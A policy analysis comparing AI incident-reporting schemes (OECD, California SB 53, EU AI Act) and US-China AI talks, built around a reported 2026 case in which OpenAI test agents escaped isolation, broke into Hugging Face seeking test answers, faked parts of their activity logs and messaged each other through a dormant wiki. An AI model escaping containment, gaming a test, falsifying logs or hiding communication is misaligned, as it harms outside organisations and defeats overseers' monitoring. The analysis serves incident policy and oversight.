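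The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) gives countries 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that they can compare reports while keeping their own laws. A ministry can use it as a standard form, but the framework doesn't oblige any company or government to fill the form in.

The OECD also runs an incident monitor based on news coverage. An AI system summarizes each event and explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard. The monitor needs no cooperation from companies, but it can list only what journalists have already reported, so it is more useful for spotting trends than for early warning.

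Under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process, the questionnaire in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* asks whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organizations, to identify risks. It also asks whether a wide range of people can use the company's own reporting channels. A foreign government can learn about a company's procedures from the answers, but not about a recent accident.

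California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

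An incident report in California can be very short. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of those models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

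The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that it would align incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". That guidance covers only high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models that matter most here. The Commission published a reporting template for those models in November 2025.

| Scheme | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
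| OECD framework | Actual harm, with hazards as a separate class | None | Each country decides | Each country decides |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | None | Anyone | Public |
| Hiroshima 2.0 | Company procedures, not single events | None for single events | The OECD | Public |
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats | State emergency office | Not public |
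| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 5 or 15 days under the code | EU AI Office, national authorities where appropriate | Confidential, but the EU can share it under agreements with other countries |

None of the five obliges a government to warn another government outside the EU.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each scheme

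In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the models isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models reached the internet anyway, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who was responsible for the intrusion when it announced it on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told both Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

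The event fits the OECD's definition, since the agents intruded on another company's property. But nobody had to report it to the OECD, and the monitor's entries show the limits of relying on news. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated the day of OpenAI's announcement. Its AI-written explanation classifies the break-in as disruption of critical infrastructure, which is a loose use of the term for a site where people share models. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) is a second entry for the same event, dated a week later, so an official who counted entries would count the break-in twice. This second entry names ChatGPT as the system involved, whereas OpenAI mainly blames a research model that it never released.

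Under the Hiroshima framework, a participating company could describe in its next report what it had learned, but it would have no reason to send a notice in July.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told state legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied.

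Arnold and Llerena went through that category in July and found every element uncertain. They could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception more plausible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion seems better, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to establish is a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because an incident with little damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

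If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 3 August to file a report, counting from the alert on 19 July. That deadline would have fallen almost two weeks after the public learned of the incident.

Whether the incident had to be reported under EU law is more disputed. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and Article 55 applies to models already on it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and one Commission official thinks the Act can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market.

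The best argument for a duty to report comes from OpenAI's own account. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private test data to a public page. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. If only the unreleased model had escaped, Küsters's reading would be much stronger. There would still be doubt about whether the harm was serious enough.

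OpenAI notified the Commission before lawyers had settled this question. A spokesman confirmed on 23 July that the notification had arrived (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*), which is within the code's five-day limit if the period began on 19 July. Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so the Commission can have known at most about a day before the public did.

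EU governments could therefore learn of the incident through the AI Office, although under the Act it is a matter of judgement which national authorities a company should tell. OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. For officials in Nairobi, Tokyo or Beijing, none of the five schemes provided a faster source of information than OpenAI's public announcement.

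The warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in are a reason to count near misses as incidents. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and noticed forbidden internet access. A 15-day reporting deadline starting then would have expired by mid-June, about a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that staff will understand what they have seen. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' communications were.

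### What companies do not report

Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and they usually learn of them from companies. When OpenAI's disclosure came out in July, KQED noted that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents. Anthropic soon disclosed that a review of more than 140,000 of its own test runs had found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. Meta disclosed an incident as well.

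Companies also fail to notice incidents, or keep them quiet. For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts before outside researchers found it. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI had not reported the incident. A foreign government without a contact at the AI Office is unlikely to be able to tell whether a report exists when two news organizations that follow Brussels closely disagree about it.

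Euractiv's main story covered a separate claim by independent researchers that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed it had received no formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. A regulator that relies on the company's account has little basis for judging which version is right.

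OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face incident. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does little to help other governments judge whether OpenAI would catch the next incident sooner.

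The EU can now demand information from AI companies instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can run its own evaluation of a model. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on grounds that include supplying incomplete information. California's SB 53 gives the state much weaker powers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

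Domestic reporting deadlines also limit how quickly governments can warn each other. Suppose two governments agree to share warnings within 24 hours of learning about an incident. If a company has 15 days to tell its own government, the other government may not hear until day 16, even if everyone follows the rules. Governments that want fast warnings first need to require companies to report quickly, at least for incidents that may spread.

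### Deciding when to alert other governments

Several groups have tried to define which incidents need an international response. The most detailed attempt comes from a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart with eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident, send an alert, or discard it. Some events trigger escalation immediately. Others qualify if they reach at least the fourth level of severity and are spreading across borders.

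A flowchart like this is attractive because officials in different countries could reach the same answer while still choosing their own responses. The Hugging Face break-in would be a borderline case for escalation, because the damage was limited but the agents escaped and reached into outside companies. An alert seems the most sensible result, since other governments could have checked their own networks without organizing a joint response.

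The taskforce then tested its criteria in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, which applied them to ten real and constructed incidents involving cyberattacks, weapons, psychological harm and groups of AI agents. The criteria depended on clear definitions and available data as well as on the trigger rules, and gaps in the definitions or data produced systematic blind spots. In the wiki case, for example, even a perfect trigger would not fire if no company or regulator knew that agents were using an abandoned website to communicate.

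Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that definitions must cover patterns of incidents. One teenager's harmful conversation with a chatbot may look like a domestic matter, but 200 similar cases in 15 countries would suggest a fault in the model. National authorities would spot this only if they compared minor reports, and a channel restricted to emergencies would leave those reports out.

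The Athens Roundtable report addresses this by proposing two levels of reporting. Companies would have to report severe incidents immediately and could report near misses voluntarily. The report also recommends secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and national systems that can exchange reports without having identical rules. Some participants doubted that a global standard could work because countries differ so much in their risk tolerance and institutions. The two-level design is sensible, but under a voluntary rule OpenAI could have chosen not to report the near miss in May that was the most useful warning about Hugging Face.

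The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a narrower proposal. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* outlined a notification channel after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, before the two governments agreed on one in September. The proposed channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about an incident. Civilian agencies would run it and use it for routine exchanges, so that staff would know how it worked before an emergency. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side, with technical support from CAISI, the government's testing center. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

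Karson and Koh have good reasons for wanting a new US-China line. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate military line require 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh think civilian agencies would be less likely to cut contact during a political dispute, though they accept that it could happen on any US-China channel.

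Their definition covers a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not qualify, because the company contained it without outside help. A break-in by the same agents at a similar company in Hangzhou, with the same limited damage, would not qualify either, but the Chinese government could mistake it for an American attack. A better definition would also cover any incident that another government could mistake for a hostile act, however little damage it did.

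Another weakness of the outline is that it sends clearly hostile incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms. That is reasonable once investigators know who is responsible, but Hugging Face did not know for at least four days after it announced the break-in. A useful channel would have to accept a first message in which the sender reports only that an attack is under way and that its source has not been identified.

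### American and Chinese reporting duties

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main duties to report incidents come from the states. New York gives companies about 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. It also describes China's frameworks as requiring "rapid reporting" of serious incidents.

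China's system is more centralized. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and President Xi Jinping has called for systems for risk warning and emergency response. The Cyberspace Administration, which is close to the political leadership, oversees security assessments of models before release. If a Chinese company reported an incident to the agency, the information would already be with a national body that could join a call to Washington.

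In California, an incident report would first go to a state office that has no role in diplomacy. Because the federal government leads on national security, Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for restricting what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. The federal government might therefore know less than the state does about an incident in California, even though it would be responsible for warning the Chinese government.

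This gives China the shorter route on paper. But Karson and Koh judge incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, and a short route is of little use if companies don't report incidents. They would still set up the channel now and improve domestic reporting at the same time. That seems right for emergencies, as long as neither government treats the other's silence as proof that nothing has happened.

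The two countries' reporting duties also need to cover similar events. If China required its companies to report any loss of control while the United States required reports only when someone was injured, China would have more to share and could conclude that the United States was hiding something. Governments could reduce that suspicion by exchanging their definitions of an incident before they share any reports.

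### Blame, attack and confidentiality

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a mostly voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most face the most scrutiny. A developer that had a similar incident in June and kept quiet might draw no attention.

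According to the Athens Roundtable report, making every report compulsory doesn't solve this, because companies may comply by filing poor-quality reports. The Frontier Model Forum adds that short deadlines can backfire if the form is designed for incidents whose root cause is already known. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full account after the company has dealt with the incident. This would also suit governments, which need to hear about an incident quickly but can usually wait for an explanation.

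No-fault rules address the fear of blame. Under the Commission's template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is modest, since the facts in a report may still lead an investigator to a violation. A stronger rule could bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them investigate the event by other means. Complete immunity would go too far, because a careless company could escape liability by filing first.

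Aviation offers a model for finding the causes of AI incidents. Küsters notes that independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, whereas the EU exempts AI models at the testing stage. Foreign governments would also find an independent investigator's report easier to trust than a developer's summary.

Confidentiality can encourage companies to share more. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and to use it only for safety and security. The Forum says that this led to concrete improvements in the first year. It doesn't give examples, so outsiders can't check this, but competitors have kept the exchange going. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission and member states share incident information with countries that sign confidentiality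 agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision.

A confidentiality agreement would be less convincing between Washington and Beijing, because it does little to protect details of a security flaw from a government that might exploit them. The first message should therefore be harmless even if the recipient misuses it. It could give the time of the incident, the type of system affected, whether the activity is continuing, and a contact for questions. The technical details could wait until engineers have fixed the flaw, unless the recipient's own networks need them sooner.

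Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that independent researchers and even employees of rival companies asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face break-in, and that they could do so only because OpenAI had published an account. Regulators could keep a report's contents confidential and still publish the date they received it and the type of incident. The Commission could have cleared up the conflicting stories about the German wiki this way without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

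## Whether limited first steps lead to more

Supporters of staging expect a modest agreement to make the next one easier. Their case depends on this happening fairly often, because a telephone line or a talk about test methods offers little protection by itself. The official talks between the United States and China since 2024 are the most recent test of this expectation, and several older agreements show what followed similar first steps.

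### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations raised different complaints and issued no joint statement, and no second round followed.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Kimmel cites the nuclear talks as a precedent for his proposed working group on AI.

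AI returned to the agenda when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the rapid spread of powerful systems had made both countries more worried about misuse. But Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by "stability", an ambiguity that suited both. Shortly before the next summit in September, Kimmel still found few details about the AI talks and no guarantee that they would happen.

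The talks began on 20 September in New York, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The two teams discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). The ministry may have meant the first within that framework, but it still presented the talks as a new start rather than a continuation of Geneva.

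Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House then confirmed in a fact sheet (reprinted in Tulsa Today, *Reciprocal Relationship with China*, 2026) that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

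The presidents themselves seem to have done little of the work. Trump told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. People involved on the Chinese side likewise told the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, for its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that time had been very short and that the governments would take up specific issues in November.

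The economic teams were already in their eighth round, so AI talks held within the trade consultations could use their schedule and contacts. But a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could then stop the AI talks too. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, although climate had nothing to do with the dispute.

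### Testing practices and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent put model testing on the public agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Besides the exchange of testing practices, he expected the governments to discuss keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reported.

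He described the channel more precisely than the September texts had. Each government would be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If that is the final scope, it omits the common situation in which a government cannot tell whether an incident involved its own models. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the victim did not know for days whose agents were responsible.

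Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the best evidence in the talks that a small step can lead to a larger one, because the 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons. If the new understanding holds, the two governments will have extended the principle of human control to all major military operations in two years and under a different American president.

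The understanding may be less significant than it appears. It was not in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, whereas both governments had published the one from 2024. Bessent's wording also varied. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions" and at another of "no major military operation", which would leave out many smaller decisions. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since it would cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under wartime pressure.

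Exchanging testing practices would require more disclosure than this principle did. Neither government has said that the presidents or their teams exchanged testing practices in Shenzhen.

### How the two governments describe the talks

The September texts nearly match, but the accounts move apart after that.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
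| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Model testing | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Not listed in the public summary |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | People involved in any military decision | AI should remain under human control, with no mention of the military |
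| Rules, after Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | Joint work to prevent security risks |

The White House said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout, and a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the wording the Americans had chosen. This difference in terms looks trivial for now. It would become a problem if American officials later applied "super intelligence" only to the most capable systems, because Washington would then think the channel covered fewer incidents than Beijing did.

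The difference over testing is more important. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, covered Bessent's speech for Xinhua, China's state news agency. They reported that the dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but didn't mention the testing practices or the alert channel. They may have left these out for lack of space, but China's public summary of the September agreement didn't list testing either, so dangerous-capability evaluation is on the agenda only in the American account.

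Some Chinese outlets have come close to discussing dangerous-capability evaluation. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that the November round should settle which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, a definition officials would need some kind of test to apply. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither article commits the Chinese government to anything, but both suggest that the topic is acceptable to raise in public.

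The accounts of Shenzhen are harder to compare because they are mostly second-hand. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi asked the two countries to prevent security risks and ensure that AI remains under human control. Trump went further, telling Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). That fits his opposition to global regulation only if he wants Washington and Beijing to write the rules by themselves, and he has not said what those rules would be.

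### The round due in November

The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had confirmed 27 November for the second round and that their teams had already discussed the agenda and participants several times, online and in person. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin also described the round as still to come. But by 5 December there appeared to be no public report that it had taken place.

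Officials may have met quietly, postponed the round, or counted Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times, in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), had read the September text in that last way, and the American phrase "by November" would allow it. But Caixin and UDN both treated the round as a separate meeting, so the last explanation seems the least likely.

The silence is more significant because the same negotiators were announcing other meetings. A farm trade group under the new US-China Board of Trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). The ministry had also commented on the first round of AI talks in September.

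There is little public information about the channel either. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, or what a government should do after an alert. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but a treasury secretary and a vice-premier are unlikely to take emergency calls themselves. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident might be a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. Each would require different people to staff the channel.

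Yuyuan Tantian's list of unsettled questions is just as basic. The governments still had to decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. A voluntary channel has no obvious answer to the last question.

At a Brookings discussion in October, two American specialists on China had said that success in November would mean a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chan wanted to begin with "selective sharing", such as discussing incidents that are already public, and build from there. The governments could still adopt his suggestion at short notice, because it would not require them to reveal secrets or agree on a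 definition.

Ten weeks is too soon to call the AI channel a failure, and it is not unusually late compared with two other US-China efforts. The presidents agreed on the Board of Trade in May, but it started work in late September, and its farm group first met in late November, six months after the agreement. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents has also moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

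### Which explanation fits the dates

Growing trust, leaders' decisions, and the incidents and model releases of 2026 could each explain how AI moved up the agenda. For each main step, the table lists the evidence for each explanation.

| Step | Leaders | Incidents and new models | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Biden and Xi had agreed to them six months earlier | No well-known incident | The Chinese protested against technology restrictions |
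| Nuclear understanding, November 2024 | Made at their meeting in Lima | No well-known incident | No second round of AI talks |
| Agreement to talk, May 2026 | Made at the Beijing summit | A month after Britain published its results on Claude Mythos | No government AI talks for two years |
| First Bessent-He talks on AI, 20 September 2026 | Three days before Xi's state visit | Two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in | Twelve days after US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation |
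| Military understanding, 19 November 2026 | Made at the Shenzhen meeting | After OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into an Australian government data portal | Three days after new American limits on chips |

Growing trust is the explanation that fits these events worst. If trust had built up gradually, the Geneva talks should have led to more meetings on harder subjects. Instead, 28 months passed before the next official talks on AI, and the governments resumed them during a public quarrel over copied models. They may have come to trust each other a little more since September, but that came too late to have caused the agreement reached that month.

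Leaders' decisions fit the timing best. Every step in the table took place at a meeting of presidents, prepared for one, or carried out a decision made at one. If the break-in had determined the timing, officials would probably have met within days or weeks of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The first known talks came 61 days later, when a state visit was about to begin. Chan said at Brookings that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese institutions a "green light from the top".

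But the presidents met so often in 2026 that almost anything the governments agreed that autumn would have fallen close to a summit. Officials may also have had private contacts in July that neither government disclosed. And the presidents were meeting mainly about trade and security, so the talks on AI may have advanced because so many meetings were scheduled, not because either president gave AI much thought. Trump's remark about how little time they spent on it supports this.

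Incidents and new models seem to explain the content of the agreement better than its timing. In May the Chinese foreign ministry spoke only of a dialogue on AI. By September, after the summer's break-ins, the governments had agreed on a channel for incidents. Researchers had already outlined such a channel, so negotiators could take up an existing idea. The break-ins cannot explain why the presidents agreed to talk, because they had agreed two months before the break-ins. Concern about powerful new models might explain it, as the South China Morning Post's report suggests.

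Chan also suggests that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But the measured lead was shrinking at the time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 15% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9% behind in May and 3% behind by early October, according to China Daily. Trump's confidence may not depend on benchmarks. A narrower gap could have made talks more attractive to American officials, since an accident with a Chinese model would now be about as dangerous as one with an American model.

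It seems most plausible that summits determined when the governments acted and that incidents influenced what they chose to do. If so, staging depends on having a modest proposal ready when two presidents need something to announce, and less on confidence built between negotiators than its supporters usually suppose.

### An unanswered call and a broken pledge

An earlier US-China agreement shows that a first step can stall. The two countries' militaries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to use the link to reach his Chinese counterpart. China's military did not take the call, and the country's defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

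The equipment worked, but Chinese leaders stayed silent to show displeasure, and they could do the same on an AI channel. However, the balloon dispute was over a deliberate act, and both governments already knew whose balloon it was. After an intrusion by an AI agent, the targeted government may badly want to know whether the other one ordered it. It would then have a stronger motive to answer the other government's call, though it might not believe what it heard.

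The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft failed in a different way. American officials said publicly in 2018 that China was breaking it. The security firm FireEye had found in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so it is unclear how much the pledge contributed.

Along with the pledge, the two governments took a smaller step of the kind that supporters of staging recommend: they set up a regular ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. It met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. The Trump administration replaced it with a new dialogue, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. Officials met regularly for about two years, but the habit did not survive a change of government and a trade dispute.

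Military talks about safety at sea have lasted much longer. The two countries signed an agreement on them in 1998. China suspended the meetings in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Officers met in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen summit and agreed on topics for 2027 (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). A separate working group on crisis communication deals with the problem that the balloon exposed. It held its fourth meeting in Washington in early November.

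The maritime agreement is the strongest precedent for these two governments moving from a limited first step to a larger one. It survived a long suspension and, after 16 years, led to more substantial rules of behaviour for encounters between their militaries' ships and aircraft, adopted in 2014. Ships and aircraft changed slowly enough in that time for the rules to remain useful, but AI negotiators will have far less than 16 years.

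### Nuclear accidents and cyber contacts

Two worldwide notification systems took very different lengths of time to set up, and the quicker one followed a disaster. On 28 April 1986 workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from the Chernobyl accident two days earlier, which the Soviet government had not announced. On 5 May the G7 leaders, meeting in Tokyo, called for an international convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) drafted a text over the summer, and governments opened it for signature on 26 September. It came into force on 27 October, 175 days after the G7's call.

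That figure slightly overstates the achievement, because the convention needed only three countries' consent to come into force, and many important ones joined later. The drafters could also work from voluntary guidelines on the same subject, which the IAEA had published in January 1985. Both sides of the argument about staging can use this case. The guidelines did not make the Soviet Union warn its neighbours in the crisis they were meant for, but they helped governments reach a stronger agreement within six months of it.

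The convention requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of a release that could matter for their radiological safety. Governments have used the system, most prominently in 2011, when Japan kept the IAEA informed about the Fukushima accident. But the system has not ended concealment. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium that had probably come from the southern Urals. Russia denied having had an accident, and no government reported a release. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to endanger health, so the country responsible could have argued that it had no duty to report. Governments would have the same excuse for not reporting AI incidents if the threshold for reporting were high.

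The UN's directory of cyber contacts, which only lists whom to call, took far longer. A group of government experts that included Americans, Chinese and Russians recommended it in 2015. UN members returned to the idea in 2021, settled the design in July 2023 and opened the directory on 9 May 2024, almost nine years after the recommendation. Taking part is voluntary, and around the time of the launch only about half of UN members had named a contact.

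There is little evidence that anyone has used the directory in a real emergency. The public record consists mostly of practice exercises and regular tests in which the UN checks whether the contacts reply. Governments rarely disclose messages about cyberattacks, so they may have used the directory without saying so. Outsiders can confirm that the contacts exist and that many answer, but not that the directory has ever prevented a misunderstanding.

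Having 193 members does not fully explain the nine years, because the nuclear convention was open to just as wide a group. Governments were under more pressure to agree on that convention, since radioactive dust had fallen on several of their countries in the same week and their voters knew about it. Cyberattacks were frequent in the years after 2015, but no single attack had the same effect on all governments at once.

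### How far the precedents apply to AI

These cases are too few to estimate odds from, and because they are well known, they may not be typical. People remember an unanswered call or a convention that followed a disaster, but they rarely write about a contact list that worked. The cases show that a binding notification system can take six months and a contact list nine years, but not how likely either outcome is for AI.

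AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that make notification harder. Anyone with a detector can measure radiation, and weather data can help trace it to its source, but the traces of an AI agent's intrusion may be in the private logs of the company that ran it. The Soviet government operated the reactor at Chernobyl and knew about the fire within hours. The American government depends on companies to tell it what their models have done, so it could fail to send a warning even if it were honest.

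In one respect, governments may find it easier to send a first message about an AI incident than to call about a military collision. A balloon or a spy ship belongs to a government, which must defend or disown it. When a company loses control of an AI agent, the company is embarrassed first, and the government can report the incident while blaming someone else, much as Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers in the summer.

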